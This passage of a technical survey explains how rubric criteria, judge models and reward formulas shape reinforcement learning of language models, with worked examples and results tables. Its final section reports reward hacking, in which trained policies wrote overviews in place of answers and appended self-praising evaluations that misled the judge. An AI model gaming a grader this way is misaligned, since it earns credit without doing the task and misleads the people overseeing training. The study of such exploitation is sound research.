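A yes/no verdict is easy for a person to check, but it doesn't record partial success. If one response to the grandparents' request explained four of its five technical terms and another explained none, both would fail the criterion on plain words. With a score from 0 to 100, the judge could rate the first response higher, which would reward the policy for improving before it fully meets the criterion.

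However, finer scales leave more room for disagreement. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, cites two studies in which finer labels lowered agreement. Judges may also use a scale differently from people. One of Rao and Callison-Burch's nine sets contains essays by learners of English. Human raters put 36.3% of their scores in the top two levels, whereas none of the three language models put more than 4.2% there. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so it would cancel a shift that affected all responses equally. But the policy can't learn which of two good responses is better from a judge that hardly ever uses the top of the scale.

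A fine scale also doesn't help if the question is too broad. In RLCF's Spanish example, the judge gave the garbled translation 100 on a 0–100 scale, and the score fell to 0 only with the checklist's questions about language and accuracy.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* includes another example, a request for a sentence with the word "dense". Two sentences about a forest met the request equally well. The judge with a checklist scored them 97.3 and 96.6, while the Skywork reward model scored them 33.1 and 8.0.

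### One sample or an average

A judge model that generates text with some randomness can give the same response a different score each time, so RLCF averages 25 scores for each criterion. The mean also reflects the judge's uncertainty, since a judge that gives 0 half the time and 100 the other half averages 50.

The researchers repeated the procedure with fewer samples. On a machine with eight H100 GPUs, grading took 32 hours with 3 samples per criterion, 40 with 5, 72 with 10 and 92 with 25. The time grows more slowly than the number of samples, presumably because the judge processes the request and response only once, and each extra sample adds only a short score to generate.

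On IFEval and InFoBench, the trained models did about equally well with any of these sample counts. On FollowBench, with fewer than 25 samples, the gains were less consistent and the results were significantly worse for constraints on content and situation. Five samples may therefore be enough for clear requirements, while ambiguous ones benefit from more.

Averaging a judge's verdicts over several samples reduces random error but not the errors the judge makes every time. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that its training judge repeated its own verdicts 98.3% of the time but matched human verdicts on only 89.3% of criteria. More samples from that judge would do little to improve its agreement with humans.

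### Programs for countable properties

Language models are unreliable at counting letters or checking for exact keywords, but a short program can do both easily. In RLCF, a model writes such a program only if it is highly confident that the program can verify the requirement exactly. RLCF then scores the program's result as 0 or 100 and averages it with the judge's score.

If the program is correct, averaging makes the score less accurate. Suppose a response has too few commas, the program gives it 0, and the judge gives it 90. The average is 45, although the response fails. But averaging protects against a bad program, such as the one in the Spanish example, which also gave the garbled text 100. If that program checked only the language, the garbled text would get 50 for language and 0 for accuracy, or 25 overall. The correct translation would still score above 95.

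The researchers also trained models with only one of the two kinds of scoring. The table shows the share of FollowBench responses that met every constraint.

| Scoring during training | All categories (%) | Format (%) | Content (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.4 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Programs only | 73.6 | 62.7 | 59.2 |
| Judge only | 73.8 | 68.7 | 55.2 |
| Both | 75.3 | 64.0 | 66.4 |

Combining the judge with programs did best overall, but the judge alone did better on format, where one would expect programs to help most. Adding programs helped most with content. When training started from the base model, adding them lowered the FollowBench score from 55.3% to 51.7%. The case for programs is strong when a check is exact, but these results don't show that programs written automatically for 130,000 checklists reliably improve performance.

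How much a program could help also depends on the judge. In RubricEval, GPT-4o correctly judged only 61.3% of criteria about item order, while gpt-oss-120b correctly judged 94.7%.

### Training the judge on human verdicts

Developers can also train the judge. For RIFL, annotators marked whether each response met each criterion and explained why. He et al. first trained Llama 4 Maverick to imitate these evaluations, using about 5,000 prompts. They then used reinforcement learning on about 14,000 prompts, where the reward was the share of the judge's verdicts that matched the annotators'.

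They measured the result with F1, which combines two quantities. If the aim is to detect unmet criteria, precision $P$ is the share of the judge's "not met" verdicts that people agree with, and recall $R$ is the share of people's "not met" verdicts that the judge also gives. The formula is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An F1 score can't be read as the percentage of correct verdicts. Suppose people mark 20 of 100 criteria as not met, and the judge also marks 20, but only 14 are the same. Precision and recall are both 0.7, so F1 is 0.7, even though the judge and the people agree on 88 of the 100 criteria.

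| Judge | F1 against human verdicts |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, untrained | 0.515 |
| After imitating human evaluations | 0.656 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 0.728 |
| o3-mini, untrained | 0.723 |

Training on human verdicts thus brought a weak judge up to the level of o3-mini, a reasoning model that did not have this training. The held-out test cases came from the same annotation project as the training data, so the trained judge may do worse on other kinds of request. He and colleagues also found that the policy exploited the trained judge less easily than the untrained one.

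### Errors with a correct rubric

Even with human-written rubrics, judges in *RubricBench* chose the preferred response only about 85% of the time. The researchers attribute part of the remaining error to ambiguous preferences and part to judges misapplying the criteria.

In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a function that places planets at random. One response contained the whole function and the other only a partial patch. The judge identified the patch's failure to meet this requirement but chose it anyway because its explanation was better, treating a mandatory criterion as if another strength could offset it.

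Another rubric required a screenplay and a real NFL quarterback. One response was a screenplay about a fictional player. The other wasn't a screenplay and put a real quarterback in college football instead of the NFL. The judge counted the criteria each response met and chose the screenplay because it met four of the five. Counting gave every criterion equal weight, although people considered some more important than others.

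In a third case, two responses about drinking water met every criterion. The judge broke the tie using a reason outside the criteria, favoring one response as slightly more consistent with healthy habits. In the fourth, the SQL case mentioned earlier, the judge chose the code that compiled but did not convert anything.

A developer can prevent some of these errors by asking the judge only for a verdict on each criterion and combining the verdicts with a formula. The judge correctly found the planet patch incomplete, and a formula with a large enough weight on completeness would have reflected that in the score. A formula would also have scored the two responses about water equally. But it would have repeated the quarterback error if all five criteria had the same weight. Judges that read a rubric and return a single overall rating, as in the most successful version of RaR, are still prone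 to all four problems.

RubricEval's main results show that separate verdicts can also be wrong. The table gives balanced accuracy for the four judges evaluated on both sets of tests.

| Judge | Easy set (%) | Hard set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6 | 75.9 |
| o3-mini | 87.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9 | 63.9 |
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 56.0 |

GPT-4o did little better than guessing on the Hard set. o3 scored highest, with 84.8%, but it had helped set the answers. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0%. In a sample of 160 tests from both sets, people agreed with 85% of the answers, so roughly one in seven may be wrong. The tests exclude all criteria that the four models agreed on from the start, so these figures understate how well the judges do on ordinary criteria.

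Model judges most often had trouble with criteria that lack a clear boundary, such as whether a response stays on topic, completes the task or keeps to an assigned role. They also had trouble with format structure, which a program can often check better.

### Credit for missing content

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tests whether a judge's verdict depends on the required content. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met. Fan and Yoon call this "vacuous credit".

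One experiment used 1,000 responses that had received credit for a criterion during training on HealthBench. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each response. The first removed everything that satisfied the criterion but kept general statements, and the second removed general statements but kept the required content. The judge then scored both versions.

| Judge | Credit kept without the required content (%) | Credit kept without the general statements (%) |
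|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8 | 95.0 |

After the first edit, a reliable judge would withdraw credit in almost every case. GPT-4o-mini did so in only 18% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in about 30%. These results depend on GPT-5.5 having removed all of the required content, but incomplete edits would have to be very common to explain rates this low. The test is also useful to developers because it needs no human verdict on the original response.

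As a remedy, Fan and Yoon ask the judge for three scores between 0 and 1 on each criterion $k$. The satisfaction score $s_k$ measures whether the response fulfils the requirement, the coverage score $v_k$ whether the necessary information or action is there at all, and the support score $e_k$ whether the response and the permitted evidence back it up. The criterion then earns credit $c_k$ equal to its lowest score:

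$$c_k = \min(s_k,\, v_k,\, e_k)$$

The response about regional guidelines could no longer earn credit from a generous satisfaction score if the judge gave it 0 for coverage. Removing these checks and a related limit on unsupported claims from the full training procedure lowered the score on the hard part of HealthBench by 1.22 points and on a test about dental X-rays by 2.59 points. Each result comes from a single training run, so the differences are uncertain, especially the smaller one.

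Wording a criterion as an action the judge can look for, such as "asks for the patient's location," can also help. If the criterion is "considers the patient's location," the judge might give credit for a general remark about regions.

### Specialised decision models

A judge built differently might make different errors. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. These models return probabilities for a fixed set of answers, such as "met" and "not met", and write no explanation. They score a whole rubric in one request.

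Jev and the Decider were compared with three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which judged one criterion per call. All five models judged the same 5,003 combinations of response and criterion. Two of the nine sets have yes/no criteria, and the other seven mostly use graded levels. In 27 comparisons with the language models, Jev was significantly more accurate in 4 and less accurate in 4. The Decider was more accurate in 8 and less accurate in 5.

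| Judge | HealthBench, yes/no criteria (%) | Chemistry answers, yes/no criteria (%) | Cost relative to Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 77.1 | 81.0 | 1 |
| Decider | 75.4 | 80.3 | about 0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.4 | 77.8 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.6 | 76.1 | 325 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76.4 | 79.2 | 66 |

Judging everything with Jev cost about six cents. At the same prices, the 120 verdicts for a group of 16 responses would cost about 49 cents with Gemini, 4 cents with Luna and 0.15 cents with Jev. A decision model is therefore a serious option for judging yes/no criteria during training, although this study didn't train a policy with one.

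The errors overlapped more than hoped. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each set with graded levels, 84 in all, and checked the three language models' answers to the same items. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of cases, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

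Some of these may not be real errors. Of the 72 from sets with several raters, 62 were on cases where the raters disagreed with each other. The judges also read the researchers' versions of the criteria, which may have left out conventions the raters knew.

Either way, adding a second judge helped little. Letting Jev answer when it was confident and passing the rest to one of the three language models beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with the confidence threshold chosen in hindsight. Voting among the judges gave no clear gain. Making the second judge a more expensive model from one of the same companies didn't solve the problem either.

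### High agreement and the errors that matter

Current judges can agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), a benchmark of assistants that serve groups of people, GPT-5.6-sol judged whether each response passed and matched the majority of three annotators in 88.9% of cases, while the annotators agreed with each other in 86.3%. The judge and every annotator ranked the three tested systems in the same order.

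That is good evidence for using the judge to compare systems, where errors on individual requests can average out. But training uses the differences between responses to the same request. Average agreement counts every verdict equally, whether or not it affects those differences.

Suppose the policy writes eight responses to the grandparents' request, and the judge checks each one against a rubric of ten equally weighted criteria, giving 80 verdicts in total. All eight responses meet the same nine criteria, but four fail the tenth because they use unexplained technical terms.

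| What the judge gets wrong | Correct verdicts | Effect under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Fails all eight responses on a criterion they all meet | 72 of 80 (90%) | None, because every reward falls by the same amount |
| Passes all eight responses on plain words | 76 of 80 (95%) | The policy learns nothing about plain words |
| Reverses all eight verdicts on plain words | 72 of 80 (90%) | The policy learns to use unexplained terms |

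The judge in the second row has the highest agreement with people, but its scores remove the only useful difference between the responses. The other two judges have the same agreement with people as each other. One of them is harmless, but training on the other's scores would teach a model the opposite of what the requester wanted.

Differences between real judges need not cancel out. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trained policies with pairs of judges and excluded responses on which the two disagreed too much. This removed about a quarter of 25,600 responses, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.61% of those removed. Equal leniency toward every response would not have affected the policy's training, but greater leniency toward serious faults helps the responses that have them. For example, one response argued for overriding a child's refusal to donate bone marrow when an essential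 criterion required it to argue the opposite, and GPT-4o-mini rated it far more leniently than the other judge did.

Agreement between judges is even weaker evidence, because they make many of the same errors. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes an attempt to clarify rubrics without human labels. On a set of summaries, the clarified rubrics made the judges agree more with each other but did not detectably change their agreement with experts.

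Even average accuracy on pairs of responses can be a misleading guide to how well a reward trains a model. RLCF's checklist scores predicted people's preferences on the benchmark RewardBench less accurately than the Skywork reward model did (80.7% against 89.9% on difficult chat requests), but the model trained with checklists followed constraints better than the one trained with Skywork.

Because training depends on the order of the responses, a developer might ask the judge to compare them directly. *SoK* describes a study in which lawyers' comparisons recovered the intended order of answers almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely did. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), every model tested also did better with comparisons than with rubric scores. But a comparison alone doesn't show which requirement decided it. Asking for a comparison with a reason for each criterion might keep the accuracy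 of comparisons and also show which requirements mattered, though *SoK* lists a similar idea as untested.

A developer who keeps separate verdicts can measure the relevant errors more directly. People would label several responses to each request, and the developer would calculate the judge's agreement with those labels only on criteria that some of the responses meet and others don't. In the example, that leaves the eight verdicts on plain words. The harmless judge gets all eight right, the one that passes every response gets four right, and the one that reverses the verdicts gets none right.

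## Combining the verdicts into one reward

A formula combines the judge's verdicts into one number. It determines which failures a response can make up for by meeting other requirements. Someone who asks for a list of hikes may consider one missed requirement trivial and another unacceptable, but users rarely specify this in the request.

Under GRPO, a reward matters only in comparison with the others in its group. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a common form of the algorithm, which divides each response's distance from the group's average by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the advantage:

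$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Adding the same amount to every reward in the group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged.

### Weighted sums

In the explicit version of RaR, the judge gives a verdict $z_k$ of 0 or 1 on each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

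Gunjal and colleagues gave each label the same weight for every question: 1.0 for "Essential", 0.7 for "Important", 0.3 for "Optional" and 0.9 for "Pitfall" (0.8 in their first release). In the formula, a criterion counts the same whatever else the response does, so several small merits can outweigh one serious failure.

The score can conflict with the labels. The prompt defines an essential criterion as one without which the response is invalid, but in the rubric about sodium bicarbonate, a response that met every criterion except the safe dose would still earn 4.3 of the 5.3 total weight, for a score of 0.81.

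The pitfalls are also worded inconsistently. Gunjal and colleagues say that they phrase pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so that meeting one earns credit. But in their prompt they tell the generator to begin pitfalls with "Does not mention" or "Recommends" and to give them negative weights. The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric accordingly describes a fault, failing to mention the risks of rapid overcorrection, while the one in the boric acid rubric describes good behaviour, not making a certain false assumption. If a judge reads both literally, a positive weight rewards the fault in the bicarbonate rubric, and a negative weight penalises the good behaviour in the boric acid rubric.

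A response might recommend the full 780 milliequivalents without a warning and meet only the criteria for the formula, the patient's data and the base deficit. It should score 2.0 out of 5.3, or 0.38, but it scores 0.55 under the literal reading. The same reading lowers a perfect response's score from 1 to 0.83. A sensible judge may correct for the wording, but the reward formula doesn't ensure this.

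Other systems, including *RAR^2*, give faults negative weights and leave them out of the denominator, so each fault is a fixed deduction that other merits can offset. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical and other rubrics, describes a version that also limits the score to between 0 and 1. Once the score reaches 0, further faults don't lower it, so a bad response and a worse one get the same reward in GRPO. *V-Rubrics* (2026), on training models to describe images faithfully, instead treats a confirmed pitfall as a veto that removes the credit for the answer and for all positive criteria, which suits dangerous mistakes better than small ones.

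### One overall rating

RaR's most successful version replaces the sum with the judge's overall rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1. In Gunjal and colleagues' notation, the judge is a function $f_\phi$ of the request, the response and the weighted criteria:

$$r = f_\phi\big(x, y, \{(w_k, d_k)\}_{k=1}^{K}\big)$$

Here $d_k$ is the text of criterion $k$. This method assumes that the judge can work out how the requester would balance the criteria in each case. These are the results from the first release:

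| Reward | HealthBench, 1,000 conversations (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| Weighted sum, o3-mini rubrics | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Weighted sum, GPT-4o rubrics | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| Overall rating, o3-mini rubrics | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| Overall rating, GPT-4o rubrics | 31.9 | 36.6 |

The overall rating did better in all four comparisons, by 2.1 to 6.3 points. On GPQA-Diamond, the weighted sums did worse than ratings without any rubric, and one only matched the untrained model's 30.3%. Those scores are noisy, however, with standard deviations of up to 5 points over four evaluations.

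Gunjal and colleagues conclude that a judge balances criteria better than fixed weights do, although a weighted sum is more transparent. Another possible explanation for the judge's advantage is that a judge that reads the whole rubric can use context to interpret a badly worded pitfall.

The advantage doesn't seem to come from the judge's use of the stated priorities. In a later experiment with overall ratings, the trained model scored 38.8% on HealthBench without the priority labels and 37.2% with them. Removing the pitfalls made no difference. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, which suggests that the additional criteria helped.

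### All or nothing

RIFL's strict reward is the product of the verdicts, so a single failure makes it 0:

$$r_{\text{all}} = \prod_{k=1}^{K} z_k$$

This assumes that every criterion is necessary and that an almost complete response is worth no more than a useless one. He and colleagues compared it with the fraction of criteria met and with an equal mixture of the two:

$$r_{\text{frac}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k \qquad\qquad r_{\text{mix}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,r_{\text{all}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,r_{\text{frac}}$$

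The fraction assumes that all criteria matter equally. The mixture gives partial credit but adds a large bonus for completing the list.

The rubric for hikes in the Ozarks shows how much the choice matters. It has seven criteria:

1. The response recommends five to eight hikes.
2. Each section has the trail's name in a bold, italic and underlined header.
3. One to three brief paragraphs follow each header.
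4. The hikes run from shortest to longest by average completion time.
5. Each section ends with the time the hike takes.
6. The times have the format "Xhrs Xmins".
7. New trails replace two that appeared in the previous turn.

He et al. include one annotated response, which lists eight hikes and meets every criterion except the second, because its headers are only bold. This response is B in a hypothetical group of four. A meets all seven criteria. C has the wrong headers and time format. D puts the hikes in the wrong order and keeps the two trails that the requester wanted replaced. The table gives each reward, with the advantage in brackets.

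| Response | Criteria met | Fraction | All or nothing | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1.00 (+1.51) | 1 (+1.73) | 1.00 (+1.72) |
| B | 6 | 0.86 (+0.30) | 0 (−0.58) | 0.43 (−0.40) |
| C | 5 | 0.71 (−0.90) | 0 (−0.58) | 0.36 (−0.66) |
| D | 5 | 0.71 (−0.90) | 0 (−0.58) | 0.36 (−0.66) |

The fraction rule makes responses like B more likely, and the all-or-nothing rule makes them less likely. Someone who will paste the list into a formatted newsletter might agree with the stricter rule, while someone choosing a walk for Saturday probably wouldn't care about underlining. All three rules give C and D the same reward, although most people would be more annoyed by D, which ignores the change they asked for.

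Now suppose the judge wrongly passes B's headers. A and B then both appear to meet seven criteria, and all three rules give them an advantage of +1 and give C and D −1. The mistake raises B's advantage by 0.70 under the fraction rule and by 1.58 under all-or-nothing. It also lowers A's, so training no longer favors A's correct headers over B's.

If the judge instead wrongly fails A on one criterion, the fraction rule gives A and B +1 and the others −1. The all-or-nothing rule gives every response 0, so the policy learns nothing from the group.

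With imperfect judges, an all-or-nothing reward wrongly withholds credit much more often than it wrongly gives it. If each verdict has an independent 90% chance of being correct, a flawless response to the hiking request is rewarded only 48% of the time, while a response with one failure is rewarded about 5% of the time. This imbalance might be desirable if, as the work behind RLCF suggested, rewarding bad responses does more harm than rejecting good ones.

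### What RIFL's comparison found

He and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick with each rule and tested it on AdvancedIF. The scores are percentages of responses that met every criterion.

| Training reward | Complex single requests | Instructions from earlier turns | System prompts | Printed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All or nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
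| Fraction | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Mixture | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |

The mixture's three scores average 52.8, but the printed average is 55.7. That is also the printed score for complex single requests, so one of the two is probably a copying error. All-or-nothing comes first either way, but the mixture drops from second to last if the average is wrong. If the average is right, the score for single requests should be 64.3, which is also plausible.

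Compared with the untrained model, the fraction rule lowered the score on complex single requests by 10.9 points but raised the score on instructions from earlier turns by 13.4, much more than all-or-nothing did. That second category is the largest, so counting every conversation equally narrows all-or-nothing's lead to 57.3% against 55.3%, less than half the margin in the printed averages.

He and colleagues suggest that the strict rule encourages the policy to complete the whole list, which is also what the benchmark measures, and that errors in individual verdicts may make the fraction noisier. Neither idea explains why the fraction did best on earlier instructions. Rubric length doesn't explain it either. Those rubrics are the shortest, averaging about six criteria, but the strict rule did best on both the medium-length and the longest rubrics. They call the experiment preliminary, and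 it would need repeating before a developer could rely on the differences between categories.

### Making some failures decisive

A rubric can also make only certain criteria mandatory. Yu and colleagues, who train models to answer questions about images, divide criteria into "essential" and "additional". They calculate a weighted sum but set it to 0 if the response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. Additional criteria can therefore raise the reward only if the response does well enough on the essential ones.

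If replacing the two trails is the only essential criterion in the hiking rubric and the others have equal weights, D gets 0 and C keeps its 0.71. Their advantages become −1.67 and +0.19, so the rule now separates them, but it also slightly reinforces C's two formatting errors. The result depends entirely on choosing the right essential criterion, and here that choice follows from the request, which asked for the change.

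*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts criteria into groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets all of it. Let $I_g$ be the criteria in group $g$, let $q_i$ be 1 if the response complies with criterion $i$ (by avoiding the fault, if the criterion describes one), and let $W_g$ be the sum of the absolute weights in the group. The reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_g W_g \prod_{i \in I_g} q_i}{\sum_g W_g}$$

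The researchers tested whether the formula alone could change what a policy learns. They trained Qwen3-4B on medical requests and measured how much of HealthBench's detailed rubrics its responses covered and how well they met separate criteria that physicians had agreed on. Training with a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered the score on the physicians' criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. Grouping the same criteria without changing their wording recovered a third of that loss. Having the judge score the list as a whole recovered nearly 40% of it, which fits RaR's result for overall ratings.

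The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 35.0 on coverage and 36.8 on the physicians' criteria. Both scores beat the weighted sum's, but the untrained model still scored far higher on the physicians' criteria. A model, not clinicians, did the scoring for both measures.

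The researchers found the weakness of the weighted sum before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scoring them again. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. With ProRubric, naming the item raised the reward by 2.2 and deleting the advice lowered it by 2.2. Developers could run this test on their own rubrics with little effort.

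Grouping criteria also involves assumptions about intent. Suppose the hiking rubric groups its criteria into the choice and order of hikes (1, 4 and 7), layout (2 and 3), and times (5 and 6). D keeps 4/7 of the reward because its two failures are in the same group, while C keeps only 3/7 because its two are in different groups. D now scores higher than C, even though D ignored the requested change and C made two formatting errors.

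### Equal weights with unequal influence

Even when a formula gives all criteria equal weight, they may not have equal influence. Some judges return a continuous score, such as the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measure how strongly such a judge responds to each criterion. If $\bar{s}_k^{\text{met}}$ is the judge's average score on criterion $k$ for responses that really meet it, and $\bar{s}_k^{\text{unmet}}$ is the average for those that don't, the "reward gain" is

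$$\gamma_k = \bar{s}_k^{\text{met}} - \bar{s}_k^{\text{unmet}}$$

The effective weight of a criterion is $w_k\gamma_k$, where $w_k$ is its assigned weight and the gain $\gamma_k$ is how much the judge's average score rises when a response meets the criterion. If the score rises by 20 when a response has the right number of hikes but only by 5 when its paragraphs are brief, the number of hikes has four times the influence, given equal $w_k$. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gain averaged about 22 across criteria, with a standard deviation of about 9.

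Fan and colleagues rescaled the scores using the correct labels so that every criterion had the same gain, but the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. This is partly because the judge can often hardly assess a criterion with a small gain, so dividing by that gain magnifies noise. The researchers got better results by limiting how far apart any criterion can move two responses, basing the limits on the scores in the current group.

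They call a ranking "correct" if it places a response that meets more criteria higher. C and D would count as equals, so the measure captures how closely the reward follows the rubric but not which failure the requester minds more.

### Estimating quality from the pattern of verdicts

A method from September 2026 abandons the sum. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat criteria like exam questions. Each response $i$ has an unknown quality $q_i$. Each criterion $k$ has a difficulty $b_k$, the quality at which a response has an even chance of meeting it, and a discrimination $a_k$, which measures how sharply that chance rises with quality:

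$$P(z_{ik}=1) = \Phi\big(a_k(q_i - b_k)\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The reward is the quality that best explains all the verdicts on the response, given a prior assumption that qualities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$r_i = \arg\max_q \left[\sum_k \log P(z_{ik} \mid q) - \frac{q^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

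A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the criterion's text and the request. The researchers update the network during training with verdicts on the policy's latest responses. The reward does not use the rubric's importance weights.

Meeting an additional criterion always raises the reward, but the size of the increase depends on the other verdicts. For example, if a response has a 10% chance of meeting a criterion under the model, a pass shifts the quality estimate nine times as strongly as a failure would. C and D could therefore receive different rewards even though they meet the same number of criteria. The difference would come from the difficulty and discrimination of the criteria, not from the requester's wish for new trails.

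A response can even outrank another that meets more criteria. Yazdani and colleagues prove this for three criteria, where one response meets two of ordinary difficulty and the other meets only the third, which is very hard. With the settings in their proof and equal discrimination, the third criterion needs a difficulty of about 3.9 for the second response to rank higher, so an average response would meet that criterion less than once in 20,000 attempts. If the third criterion's discrimination is three times that of the others, the second response ranks higher even when all three criteria are of ordinary difficulty.

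The researchers compared this method with a plain weighted sum and two adaptive ones. POW3R rescales human weights according to how much the verdicts vary across the current responses, and DIVA weights criteria by the variance of their scores. The table shows the average share of rubric points that Qwen3.5-4B earned on four datasets.

| Training reward | Share of points (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 70.0 |
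| DIVA | 73.1 |
| Weighted sum | 73.8 |
| POW3R | 74.7 |
| Item response method | 75.5 |

Each result comes from a single training run. With two other policies, the method's share of criteria met was 0.2 points lower than the weighted sum's for one and 0.1 points higher for the other, so the advantage may not carry over to other models. The advantage was clearer on hard medical and science criteria, where Qwen3.5-4B scored 2.8 to 5.6 points higher with the method than with the weighted sum.

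The method also assumes that all criteria measure one underlying quality. This is reasonable for a science question where better answers contain more of the correct steps. It is less reasonable when a requester wants an explanation to be both short and thorough, since improving one can harm the other. Yazdani and colleagues suggest separate quality estimates for rubrics with such trade-offs but did not test this.

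### Credit for a particular weakness

*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups criteria from different science questions by shared ability, such as explaining causes or assessing evidence. Before each update, the system samples responses to find the policy's weakest ability on each question. If few responses show that ability, the system also generates some using hints about what is missing.

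An ordinary sum could dilute an improvement in the weak ability. Huang and colleagues therefore calculate that ability's advantage separately, subtract the average advantage across abilities, and add part of the difference to the final advantage. They accept the change only if it preserves the order of every pair of responses ranked the same way by the average and weak-ability advantages.

Qwen3-4B scored 71.9 on the research-question benchmark ResearchQA after this training, compared with 69.4 after ordinary rubric training. On GPQA-Diamond it scored 47.6% compared with 45.2%, but on held-out questions from the source of its training data, the difference was only 0.08 points. The two main parts of the method seem to depend on each other. On a development set of 128 questions, the full method scored 55.4 and ordinary rubric training scored 54.3. Removing the separate credit lowered the full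 method's score to 48.5, and removing the hints lowered it to 48.4.

This method gives more weight to the criteria the policy does badly on, which may not be what the requester needs most. For example, a policy might be weakest at assessing evidence when the requester only wants a short explanation of a cause.

### Does a criterion that separates responses matter to the requester?

A criterion's importance depends on what the requester wants, while how well it separates responses depends on the policy. Early in training, half the responses to the hiking request might have the right headers while all of them keep the old trails, so only the header criterion would separate them. A few hundred updates later, only the trail criterion could separate them, although the requester still wants the same thing.

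Yazdani and colleagues found that between 52% and 81% of criteria, depending on the dataset and policy, received the same verdict for every response in a group. Separation matters because such a criterion can't favour one response over another in a weighted sum, however important it is. If every response keeps the old trails, increasing the weight on replacing them won't help until the policy produces a response that replaces them. The hints in Huang and colleagues' method are one way to get such a response.

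But a developer can't decide from separation alone whether headers or trails should count more when both vary. POW3R is a reasonable compromise because it starts from human weights. It scored only 0.8 points below the item response method, which ignores such weights, but each method was run only once, so this gap isn't enough to choose between them. The test also measured points on rubrics, so it doesn't show which method requesters would prefer.

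A safer use of separation is to choose which criteria to send to the judge. In another experiment, Yazdani and colleagues selected the most informative half of the criteria for each group of responses. The trained policy's average score stayed within 0.1 points of the score from training with a weighted sum of all the criteria. A developer could use this method to reduce judging while still checking essential criteria every time and using human-assigned weights to set how much each criterion counts. If essential criteria were not always checked, the system might skip a safety requirement because responses rarely fail it.

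## How a policy learns to satisfy the rubric and not the request

If the judge gives undeserved credit for a certain kind of response, or the rubric has no criterion for a certain fault, the policy can by chance produce responses that benefit from this weakness, and training can then reinforce them. An error that is rare in a sample collected before training can therefore be common by the end.

### Early signs and added criteria

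In the first reported cases, the fault was obvious to anyone who read the responses. For example, RLCF's policies, as mentioned earlier, tended to write an overview instead of the answer. For the grandparents' request, such an overview might mention a simple definition and a familiar comparison without providing either, and a lenient judge could still credit both.

As a remedy, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* adds to every checklist a requirement that the response answer directly and suit the context, with the maximum weight of 100. The checklist about dyspraxia has five other items with a total weight of 420, so this requirement would make up 19% of the score. An overview that failed this requirement but passed everything else could still get 81%. All the main experiments include the requirement, so they don't show how much it helped.

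*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in RIFL, where policies added long evaluations of their own responses that misled the judge. RIFL's developers, He and colleagues, responded by adding the two standard criteria against self-praise and unfinished responses. Under RIFL's all-or-nothing rule, a response that fails either one gets no reward, which is a much stronger deterrent than RLCF's 19%, provided the judge notices the fault. But researchers can only write such criteria for faults they have already seen.

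### Measuring undeserved credit

To find less obvious exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science requests with existing rubrics. In each subject, they ran the training once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, changing nothing else. A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the trained policies' responses. The panel's verdicts had no effect on training.

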